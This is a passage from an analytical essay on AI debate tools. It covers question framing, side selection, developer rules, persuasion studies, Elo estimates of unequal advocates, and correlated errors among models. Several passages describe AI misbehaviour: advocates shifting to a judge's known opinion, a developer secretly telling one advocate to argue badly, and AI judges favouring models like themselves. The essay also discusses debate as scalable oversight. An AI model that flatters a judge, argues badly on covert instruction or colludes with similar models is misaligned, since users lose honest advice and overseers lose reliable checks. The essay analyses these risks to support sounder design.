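| Is the new drug dangerous? | Nobody in the trial had liver damage | Not shown |
| Is it safer than the older drug? | The older drug would have harmed about six people in a trial of 300 | Yes |
| Is it as safe as taking nothing? | The trial was too small to tell | Not shown |

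People who hear about the same trial will probably come away worried if they asked whether the drug is safe, and reassured if they asked whether it is dangerous. How the drug compares with the older one has a clearer answer, because at the older drug's rate of harm, only about one in 400 trials of 300 people would find no cases.

But somebody has to choose what to compare the drug with. Its manufacturer would prefer to compare it with the older drug, while a patient with mild pain might do better to compare it with taking nothing. "Safe" also covers every possible harm, so an advocate who loses the argument about the liver can start arguing about the kidneys. A better question would be how often the drug causes a particular harm, compared with each realistic alternative.

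Users often slant the question themselves. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI tested its models on about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, with different political slants. The models stayed close to objective when the wording was neutral or slightly slanted, but showed moderate bias when it was emotionally charged. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* gives an example of a charged question that asks why "we" are funding "racist border militarization".

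Two advocates could debate why the government funds a policy without discussing whether the question describes that policy fairly. An ordinary assistant can correct a premise before it answers, and according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified in August how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. An advocate arguing to win will correct a premise only if that helps its own side. A debate tool should therefore reword slanted questions before the debate starts and show users the new wording so that they can object to it.

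### When there are more than two possible answers

Suppose the person with the painful knee could have an injection, do exercises or take tablets, and the treatments rank like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | Injection | Exercise | Tablets |
| Safety | Exercise | Tablets | Injection |
| Convenience | Tablets | Injection | Exercise |

The person hears two treatments debated at a time and chooses the one that is better on two of the three counts. The winner then faces the remaining treatment:

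- If the injection faces exercise first, the injection wins and then loses to tablets.
- If exercise faces tablets first, exercise wins and then loses to the injection.
- If tablets face the injection first, tablets win and then lose to exercise.

Whichever treatment sits out the first debate ends up as the recommendation, so whoever sets the order decides the result, even if the advocates are honest and the person is consistent. Voting theorists call the same kind of circle in elections Condorcet's paradox.

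The order of debates also matters when one answer is true. In the COVID-19 study, people were right after about 70 per cent of debates. If the true answer had that chance of winning each debate, it would be the final winner 70 per cent of the time if it entered at the second debate, but only 49 per cent of the time if it had to win both.

A tool could avoid the problem by running a debate for every pair. The person with the painful knee would then see that each treatment beats one of the others, and that the choice depends on whether they care most about pain, safety or convenience. But this would take too long when there are more possible answers. Five answers make ten pairs, and the debates would last nearly two hours if each took eleven minutes, the length of a session in the COVID-19 study.

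### When both sides are wrong, or only one side exists

Someone with frequent headaches might ask whether screens or coffee are to blame. The real cause could be the painkillers they take on most days, since overusing painkillers can cause headaches. In a debate between screens and coffee, neither advocate would gain by mentioning this. If debate led people to the right answer 70 per cent of the time when that answer was one of the options, but one question in five offered only wrong answers, overall accuracy would be 56 per cent.

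Adding a "neither" button would help only a little, because neither debater would give the user a reason to press it. A third model could act as a critic, reading the debate and flagging anything both sides missed, but a user who has a critic might not need the debate.

Other questions have no real second side. OpenAI (2025) gave its models the example of a user who asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Under its rules, the model should just say yes and not call the question complex. A tool that debated every question would have to argue that tall people should not be allowed to play.

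### Who could choose the sides

Users know what they want to find out, but they may pick a weak opposing side. Someone on an all-meat diet could ask for a debate between that diet and living on crisps. The all-meat diet would probably win, and the person would become surer of it without having seen it compared with a sensible diet. Chong and Druckman's framing experiments suggest this could be worse than hearing no opposing side, because weak arguments sometimes pushed people towards the strong argument on the other side. Even a user who wants a fair debate may never have heard of the best alternative.

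The provider (the company that runs the tool) can find better alternatives, but it may profit from one of the answers. A provider that carries adverts for the new painkiller would benefit from comparing it with the older drug every time. Rules against open bias don't prevent this. OpenAI's 2025 rules required its models to write a critique of OpenAI when a user asked for one, but a provider can also favour itself by choosing which questions are debated.

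Those rules also let outside developers give a model a fixed viewpoint, such as opposition to affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that users may not know about it. A developer could build a debate site this way and secretly instruct one advocate to argue badly. The public website where models from different companies debate assigns sides randomly, so its developer can't always give the better model to the side they prefer, but random assignment doesn't correct a slanted question.

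Advocates can also choose which answers to defend, as in the 2018 debate game. This suits open questions, since an advocate can name a treatment that the user has never heard of. But in the knee example, whoever chooses second can always name the treatment that beats the first choice. Having both choose at the same time removes that advantage. If they choose the same answer, the tool can show the user that they agree and skip the debate. As with open consultancy, an advocate rewarded for winning may still choose whichever answer is easiest to defend.

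An outside body, such as a medical guideline panel or an electoral commission, has less to gain from the result. It could write fair questions on topics many people ask about, such as vaccines or ballot measures, but not on one person's knee problem. Public consultation is a weaker form of outside control. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review how its models behave on subjects that involve values, but the company still made the decisions. Where participants disagreed with its rules, it clarified or updated some and left others alone because the changes raised practical difficulties.

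A mixed arrangement is probably best. Outside bodies could write the questions on common subjects where mistakes have serious consequences. For everything else, a model could suggest two or three wordings, add the strongest alternative it can find, and let the user pick.

### What developers and governments require

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Objectivity is still the default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks people want to hear. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that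 most of the rules are defaults of this kind, with firm limits only where people need protection.

A debate the user asks for fits these rules easily. Anyone can already stage a rough one by asking a chatbot for the best case on each side. The fit is worse when the model starts a debate unprompted, because it would be arguing for a side the user never requested.

The October 2025 version gave detailed instructions on when to present several views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them philosophically and practically similar, so the older details are probably still a fair guide:

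| Kind of question | What OpenAI asked for in 2025 | What a debate with assigned sides does |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, such as whether the Earth is flat | Emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support | Gives each position an advocate |
| Moral, such as whether euthanasia should be legal | Usually describe the laws, norms and differing views without taking a stance | Presents two of the views forcefully |
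| Several significant views | Give the strongest arguments for each, with space in proportion to acceptance and evidence | Gives strong arguments equal space |
| No valid opposing view | Answer plainly | Creates an opposing view |

Debate fits the moral questions best. The rule about proportion is much harder to follow with two advocates. On Koehler's carbon tax question, for example, one advocate would get about 46 sentences for each sentence the other got.

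An assistant can still raise the other side without being asked. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new version, OpenAI allows the model to bring up overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but not to treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Ending an answer with one good objection would fit that description and would not require a second advocate.

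Anthropic relies more on character than on rules of action, as Mowshowitz points out. It calls *Claude's Constitution* the final authority on how its general-access models should behave, but says some specialised models don't fully fit the document. A model built to argue assigned sides could presumably be another exception. Published rules also describe only how a company intends its models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow them.

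A July 2025 US executive order requires AI systems that the federal government buys to show "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking", according to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. The order puts commercial pressure on developers but doesn't govern what they offer the public. A debate could struggle to meet both requirements, because giving two sides equal time looks neutral but is a poor way to seek the truth when one side is plainly false.

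### Whether people would read a debate

No developer of a debate tool seems to have published usage figures. The nearest evidence is on what people ask AI assistants. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 per cent of American conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 per cent were specifically about elections or voting. In about 0.01 per cent, the user asked for advice on whom or what to vote for.

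A tool that offered debates only to people who ask how to vote would therefore hardly ever run. People more often asked factual questions, such as where a candidate stands on an issue, and for those they need an accurate source more than a second advocate. Debates might be more useful in medicine or personal finance, where people also want to know what to do, but these figures don't cover those subjects.

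In Nguyen's small trial, some participants liked hearing two agents, especially when they knew less about the topic, though the agents could seem robotic and unresponsive. One agent judged actions by their consequences and the other by moral duties. Opposed values are a sensible way to choose sides on an ethical question, but they wouldn't help with a question about cloth masks. The participants had agreed to take part, so their ratings don't show how many people would open a debate on their own.

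If an ordinary answer and each speech in a debate are 200 words long, three rounds between two advocates come to 1,200 words. At 240 words a minute, the debate takes five minutes to read, compared with 50 seconds for the answer. The models have to write six times as much text, and they also have to process 3,000 words in total from rereading the earlier speeches before each new one. Running a debate after every answer would be expensive, but running one only after the 5.75 per cent of conversations that touch on politics would increase the text written by about a third.

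A shorter format with a single 200-word objection would only double the text. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments with AI judges, almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

If the debate is optional, most people may never open it. Most participants in the cartoon watchdog study never flagged a manipulative message, although some may not have noticed any. If one user in 20 reads a debate that makes its readers seven points more accurate, as in the COVID-19 study, the average gain across all users is about a third of a point. People who are confident in a false belief are probably the least likely to open one.

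Running debates by default would reach those people, but it would also reach everyone who had just received a correct answer. In the COVID-19 study, a single adviser would have matched debate if it had been right about 70 per cent of the time, and current assistants are probably right more often than that on most everyday questions. A debate after every answer could therefore easily do more harm than good.

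A more promising default is to start a debate only when the assistant is likely to be wrong. A developer could put the same question to the model several times and offer a debate when its answers differ. This would save time and computation on easy questions. It would miss errors that the model repeats every time, and users have no warning of those errors either.

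## What happens when one advocate is stronger than the other

Most experimenters give both sides of a debate the same model and the same word limit. Companies and political campaigns have no reason to be so even-handed. A drug maker could pay for the best model available, plenty of computing time and a search through its own trial data, while a free model with a web browser argues the other side.

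The theory of debate mostly assumes equal advocates. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) predicts that when debaters argue imperfectly, the stronger one will win even in situations that favour its opponent. A few protocols would protect a weaker honest side. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 design, an honest advocate with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with unlimited power. In Li and colleagues' protocol, following the rules honestly is provably the best strategy whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, one debater's winning strategy can depend in complicated ways on the other's. The protocols' guarantees apply only when the debate narrows to a small claim that the judge can settle. In an ordinary exchange of arguments, a stronger advocate can win just by being more persuasive.

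### Unequal persuaders, heard one at a time

The best measure of unequal advocacy comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with AI and human persuaders, involving 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. Like Hackenburg's 2025 study, three of the experiments measured how far one conversation moved people's agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did.

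In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The researchers also tested the AI when it had to write messages of human length at human speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds to reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
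| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points smaller |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points smaller |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points smaller |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The 6.0 in the table is based on the AI's results from the first experiment only, while the 4.6 is based on pooled results from all three experiments. Coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters, but they tied with the restricted AI.

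The restricted AI is the most relevant case for debates between AI systems because it shows how much an advantage in output alone affects persuasion. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and groups of persuaders that made more claims were generally more persuasive. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. But the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, since by the published figures the coached debaters matched the restricted AI with fewer than five claims per conversation.

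Each person heard only one persuader in a conversation, so these experiments did not test a direct contest. If opposing arguments cancelled out, someone who heard the AI on one side and an elite debater on the other would end up 4.6 points closer to the AI's position. A real opponent might do better than this by refuting some of the AI's claims, or worse if the reader overlooked the opponent's few points among the AI's many. The topics were policy questions with no agreed right answer, so the experiments measured persuasion, not accuracy.

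AI's advantage over the human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among the better informed. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the advantage had shrunk to 1.5 points.

### How large a gap cancels the advantage of being right

Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength, give a rough idea of what would happen in a direct contest. Suppose being right is worth A points and the dishonest advocate is S points stronger. The honest advocate then wins with probability

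P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − A)/400)).

Suppose arguing for the right answer is worth 80 Elo points and the dishonest advocate is 200 points stronger. The honest advocate is then 120 points behind and wins about 33 per cent of the time. If the two advocates were equally strong, the honest one would win about 61 per cent of the time.

The human judges' accuracies from the earlier comparison of truth and style can replace the illustrative 80. The table converts them into Elo points on the assumption that skill matters equally on every subject.

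| Subject of the debate | Value of being right | Truth wins, equal advocates | Truth wins, opponent 100 points stronger | Truth wins, opponent 200 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 80 | 61% | 47% | 33% |
| Unfamiliar technologies | 61 | 59% | 44% | 31% |
| COVID-19 claims | 148 | 70% | 57% | 43% |
| Hidden stories with checked quotations | 346 | 88% | 80% | 70% |

A gap of 200 points is realistic, at least with AI judges. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, a copy of GPT-3.5 that wrote 16 drafts of each argument and submitted the most persuasive won 77 per cent of the time against a copy that wrote only one draft. That is an advantage of about 210 points from extra computing alone. GPT-3.5 with 8 drafts won only 18 per cent of the time against GPT-4-Turbo with 32, a gap of about 260 points.

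Each pair argued every question twice, swapping sides the second time. So even if all of GPT-3.5's wins came when it argued for the right answer, it would have won only 36 per cent of those debates. The judge was also GPT-4-Turbo. With two weaker judges, GPT-3.5 won 25 and 30 per cent of its debates overall.

The formula may exaggerate the danger slightly, because Khan and colleagues found that being right helped skilful debaters more than weak ones. A strong advocate therefore loses more by arguing for a falsehood. Kenton and colleagues found smaller differences between strong and weak debaters when the judge had all the information the debaters had, but a user who needs a debate about a medicine rarely has that information.

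Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied a different gap, between the judge and the debaters. They estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time if the debaters were 400 points ahead of the judge in general ability. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but the debaters' capability made no difference. This last result is encouraging for people judging systems more capable than themselves, as long as neither debater is much stronger than the other.

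A weak opponent may still be better than none, just as a warden weaker than the assistant it watched still protected people. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, people who heard only an adviser arguing for the wrong answer still chose the right one 37 per cent of the time. By the formula, adding an honest opponent no longer raises that figure once the dishonest side is about 240 points stronger.

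A stronger advocate can also help the truth. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of models that discuss a question and revise their answers. Honest partners helped a model mainly when they were better at the task, but better partners were also the ones that could do harm if they were adversarial. A partner about 11 points less accurate than the others improved their answers by only about one point, even though they were quite receptive to it. Ideally, then, the true side would have the stronger advocate, but nobody knows in advance which side that is. As with style, assigning the advantage at random does little harm on average. In the illustrative example, the truth would win 58 per cent of the time instead of 61. The danger comes from an interested party that always brings the stronger model.

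### Whether people notice that their advocate is weaker

Researchers have tested unequal AI agents more directly in bargaining. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated sales of cars, electronics and property. When a weaker model bought from DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators tested, it paid 1 to 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 would have. When a weaker model sold to DeepSeek-R1, it earned 7 to 14 per cent less.

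In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade real possessions for them in four parallel markets. In two of these markets, each person had an even chance of getting the small model Haiku 4.5 or the much stronger Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

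People didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker model. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 for fairness and Haiku's 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so a user probably can't make up for a weak advocate by asking it to try harder.

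Unequal advocates could be a worse problem in a debate than in a bike sale. A seller can compare the price of a bike with other prices, but someone who reads a weak case for the truth has nothing to compare it with, and will probably mistake the advocate's weakness for weak evidence.

### Who would pay for the opposing advocate

If a drug earns its maker £100 million a year, an advocate that raises sales by 1 per cent is worth £1 million a year to the company. A million patients might each gain £5 from hearing a first-rate case against the drug, or £5 million in total, but no single patient would pay for such an advocate when their own gain is only £5.

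A rival manufacturer might pay for an opposing advocate, but it would argue for its own drug and have no reason to mention that some patients need neither drug. An insurer might pay for an advocate that argues against treatment, but it would want patients to refuse expensive drugs even when they work. So commercial sponsors could fund debates between products, while whatever free model was available would have to argue for no treatment, or for a cheap treatment that nobody owns.

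A provider that runs both advocates has some reason to make them equally good. Subscribers want reliable answers, and a reputation for fair debates could attract more customers. But if the provider earns its money from advertisers, a strong critic of their products costs money to run and can drive advertisers away. A strong critic of the provider's own product would be even less welcome. The provider could weaken the critic without forbidding criticism, by giving it a smaller model or fewer searches. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could also favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models.

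Project Deal suggests that users can't recognise a weaker advocate. If so, reputation is a poor check on mismatches between advocates. Outside testers could provide a better one by running many debates, swapping the advocates' sides and publishing how often each advocate wins.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals. A charity that could never hire a world-champion debater can now afford something more persuasive. Spending more than that may not buy much more skill. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4-Turbo with 32 drafts beat the same model with 8 drafts only 51 per cent of the time. Even with equal skill, though, a charity can't see a rival company's unpublished data.

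### Ways to make advocates more equal

Equal length limits are easy to set, and readers can check whether both sides keep to them. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with a restricted AI suggests that such limits would remove one large advantage, although it limited speed as well as length. But equal limits don't equalise skill. Khan and colleagues limited all their debaters to 150 words per argument, and GPT-4-Turbo still won 82 per cent of its debates against GPT-3.5. A short limit can also leave the honest side too little room to explain a subtle error.

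Giving both advocates the same amount of computing would stop one from choosing among 16 drafts while the other submits its first. A provider that runs both advocates can easily arrange this, but it can't easily check how much computing an outside company used to prepare its case. Even with equal computing, one advocate may have data the other lacks. Milgrom and Roberts' car buyer was safe because both dealers had the garage's report, so a debate about a drug would need rules that give both advocates the same trial results.

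If both advocates have equal access to evidence, the judge could also make it harder to win with a few hand-picked examples. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) describes two economists arguing about the minimum wage before a politician, who announces that examples from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. The rule is arbitrary, but it favours whoever has more examples to choose from. If one example in ten qualifies, an economist with 20 examples has an 88 per cent chance of having at least one that does, and an economist with 5 has a 41 per cent chance. But if the first economist's search finds only 5 of the 20, the advantage disappears, so the rule would not work if the advocates had unequal search tools.

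**Using the same model on both sides** removes most of the gap in ability, but the two advocates then share mistakes. The contest can also still be unequal. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral and other subjective questions before an AI judge. Models were more persuasive when they defended the position they already favoured. If training has left a model with a preference for its maker's products, having it debate a copy of itself won't cancel that preference. The second speaker also had an advantage when the speeches alternated, which a tool can avoid by having both advocates write each round at the same time.

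If the models differ in strength, a tool could run the debate twice, with the models switching sides the second time. Under the Elo formula, this cancels the gap whenever both debates give the same verdict. In the illustrative example, the two verdicts would agree 39 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent of those shared verdicts would be right, the same as with two debates between equals. In the other 61 per cent of cases, the tool would have to report that the result was inconclusive. The calculation assumes the two verdicts are independent, which they wouldn't be if one person read both debates, so the method suits separate judges or outside testers better than a lone user.

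**A publicly funded advocate** would argue for positions that nobody has a reason to pay for. The closest existing proposals concern agents that trade. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions a basic service for everyone and a system of credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but warns that a solution won't come easily. Credentials would be hard to apply to debate because a company would have to give up its better model and someone would have to measure persuasiveness as well as general ability.

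A public advocate would probably be cheap compared with paying human experts. Getting access to company data and deciding who instructs the advocate would be harder. A medicines regulator could plausibly run one that argues against each new drug. But the government has its own side on taxes or immigration, and the people who most distrust official advice on vaccines would probably distrust the official advocate too.

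## What two advocates built on the same model both miss

Using one model for both advocates makes them about equally skilful, but it also gives them the same gaps. Suppose two copies of a model debate which of two blood-pressure drugs a patient should take. One advocate quotes a dose that the model learned from web pages that are now out of date. The other replies with an argument about side effects but doesn't dispute the dose, because nothing in the model's training suggests that it is wrong. The user has watched the advocates attack each other's claims, so a figure that neither disputed will probably look reliable.

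Shared gaps can come from the values a model learns in training as well as from old web pages. Two copies with a strong preference for caution, for example, may both overlook the harm of delaying treatment. The provider's instructions can have the same effect. If a company tells its model not to discuss a lawsuit over one of the drugs, neither advocate will mention it.

Assigning sides helps a little, because one copy must look for faults in an answer the model would otherwise support. Copies may also catch some of each other's errors, because finding a fault is a different task from writing an answer.

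### How much shared mistakes matter

Suppose a drug trial has a flaw that either advocate would mention if it noticed, and each advocate misses such flaws 20 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss the flaw 4 per cent of the time. If their misses are correlated, the chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the chance that each misses it and ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 per cent. With a correlation of 1, it is 20 per cent, and the second advocate adds nothing.

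Correlation also changes what the user should conclude when neither advocate objects. If one trial in five has a flaw of this kind and neither advocate mentions one, the chance that the trial is flawed is about 1 per cent with independent advocates and 3 per cent with a correlation of 0.5. A user who wrongly treats these correlated advocates as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of three.

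An error often helps the side that made it, so only the opponent has a reason to object. An independent opponent would miss 20 per cent of the errors the first advocate failed to notice. If the two advocates' misses had a correlation of 0.5, the opponent would miss 60 per cent of them.

### Whether another company's model makes different mistakes

A developer could use a second company's model for one of the advocates. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong:

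| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only slightly more often than two from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second, after allowing for other factors such as accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect. On HELM, Kim and colleagues' figures imply that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74 per cent of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.9 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

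Two models can share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead compares each pair with how other models go wrong on the same question, which is a better way to find unusually similar models. But if a question misleads most models into the same mistake, a user who hears two of them is still badly served.

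Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 80 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent of questions. If they actually match on 84 per cent, the simplest version of the measure is

(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5,

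which is the same correlation as in the drug-trial example. Their own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

They compared 130 models, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind people usually talk to. Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice tests, so they don't show how often two advocates would overlook the same flaw in a long argument.

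Adding a third model as a referee may not solve the problem, because a referee that shares the advocates' misconception will probably approve it. Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy.

Studies from 2026 mostly find that different models make overlapping errors, though the amount of overlap depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, below the best single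 model's 90.5 per cent.

For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of those 15 models was right. So when one model made a mistake, another often had the answer needed to correct it, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which model to use for each question.

Results from translation are more hopeful. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. At least one model made a major error in 150 passages. In 132 of those, only one model did, and in none did all four. However, the researchers checked only translations they had flagged as unusual, so they may have missed some shared errors. A second model may be most useful on tasks like this, where models make many different mistakes rather than all repeating one popular misconception.

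Better models should still leave fewer errors, even if their remaining mistakes are more alike. Suppose two older models each miss 20 per cent of flaws, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, and two newer models each miss 5 per cent, with a correlation of 0.7. Then 8.8 per cent of flaws get past both older models, and 3.6 per cent get past both newer ones. But the second older model catches 56 per cent of what the first misses, while the second newer model catches only about 29 per cent. As models improve, users may get more accurate answers but benefit less from a second advocate.

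### Why equal skill doesn't make the sides equal

Two copies of a model can have the same general ability and still argue one side better than the other. In their 2025 debates on subjective questions before an AI judge, Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they already favoured. To identify that side, the researchers first asked each model 300 questions, then kept the 145 that every model answered consistently when the wording changed.

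In a debate between two copies, both lean the same way, so the side they favour has an advantage. To see what this could do on a factual question, suppose that being right is worth 80 Elo points, as in the earlier example of unequal advocates, and that arguing for the favoured side is worth another 50:

| What the model would have answered | Truth's advantage | Truth wins |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 130 points | 68% |
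| The wrong answer | 30 points | 54% |

If the model leans the right way on nine questions out of ten, the correct side wins about 67 per cent of all debates, compared with 61 per cent if the model has no leaning. Average accuracy improves, but debate becomes less useful on the questions a single assistant would get wrong, which are where users most need an opposing advocate.

The 50 points are only an illustration, and the experiment may exaggerate the effect. When both sides wrote each round at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question about 84 per cent of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the judge leaned the same way as the debaters, some of the advantage came from the judge rather than from better advocacy. The study also had no human judges and no questions with a known right answer.

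Rating individual arguments might not reveal the bias. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to compare arguments by the same model, it tended to rate those against that model's original view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. A developer who checked fairness this way could conclude that the losing side had argued better.

Carro and colleagues also let the models choose a side after describing a judge who disagreed with them. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely changed sides when they had no description of the judge. If advocates can choose what to defend, two copies that know the user's opinion could both adopt it, leaving nobody to challenge the user. A tool can reduce this risk by hiding the user's opinion from the advocates, as Carro and colleagues did in their later study of unfamiliar technologies.

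Speaking order can also give one of two equally matched debaters an advantage. In the 2025 study, when the speeches alternated, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six model pairings. In a three-round debate, the second speaker can answer all three of its opponent's speeches, but the first can answer only two.

By contrast, the human readers in Liu and colleagues' detective study tended to favour the accusation they read first. In the plain debates, 75 per cent chose the right suspect when the true accusation came first and 32 per cent when it came second, though the stories also differed in difficulty. Developers therefore can't assume that an order that is fair to an AI judge will be fair to people. If both advocates write each round at the same time, the second speaker no longer gets an extra reply, but the user still has to read one of them first.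 Randomising the order stops one side from benefiting across all users, but it doesn't remove the bias from any single debate.

### Choosing between equal skill and independent errors

The main studies of AI debate with human judges, such as Rahman and colleagues' on COVID-19 and Carro and colleagues' on unfamiliar technologies, used the same model for both sides. Nobody has yet tested whether people become more accurate when the two advocates are models from different companies.

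The researchers in both studies also made sure that one advocate defended the right answer, even if the model would have answered wrongly. In a public tool, the same model might write the question, propose the answers and argue for each. If the model gets the answer wrong, the right one may never enter the debate. The experiments may therefore understate the harm from shared errors.

Replacing one copy with a different model is worthwhile only if the new model is good enough. Suppose the first advocate misses 20 per cent of flaws. With illustrative figures for the correlation, different opponents would compare like this:

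| Opponent | Share of all flaws it misses | Correlation with the first advocate | Share of the first advocate's missed flaws it also misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the same model | 20% | 0.7 | 76% |
| An equally good model from another company | 20% | 0.5 | 60% |
| A weaker model from another company | 30% | 0.5 | 76% |
| A person who misses half of all flaws | 50% | 0.1 | 60% |

The weaker model catches no more of the first advocate's errors than a copy of that advocate would, and it will probably argue less persuasively. The person is much worse at finding flaws in general but catches as many of the first advocate's errors as the best alternative model does, because a person tends to miss different things than the advocate does.

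Tests by Nilayam and colleagues give some support to choosing an outside model. In group discussions, a small Qwen model gained 3.4 percentage points from a larger Qwen model that was 7.1 points more accurate, and 7.9 points from a Google Gemma model that was 9.1 points more accurate. Relative to its advantage in accuracy, the Gemma model helped nearly twice as much, though the samples were too small to be sure that this was because it came from a different family. In the five settings where the researchers could make the comparison, the group's majority answer never did better than its most influential member had done.

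A developer who wants two different models should therefore choose two of similar strength and test how often they make the same mistakes, rather than assume that models from different companies will err differently. The test questions should come from the subject the tool will cover, since two models that differ on Pali may make the same mistakes about medicine.

Separate searches could reduce shared errors even when both advocates use the same model. If each copy looks for evidence before seeing the other's case, one of them might find the current dose of the blood-pressure drug. Both should then get everything that either found, so that neither has an advantage. Separate searches won't help if both return the same outdated page. The tool could also list the factual claims that neither advocate disputed, check them against a source such as the official prescribing information, and show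 users which ones passed.

Objections written by people are probably the best way to add knowledge that a model lacks. Pharmacists could write a short list of common mistakes for each widely used drug, and the tool could require the advocates to address every item that applies. Writing lists for every possible question would be too expensive, but a few hundred drugs account for a large share of prescriptions, and pharmacists could update those lists whenever the guidance changes.
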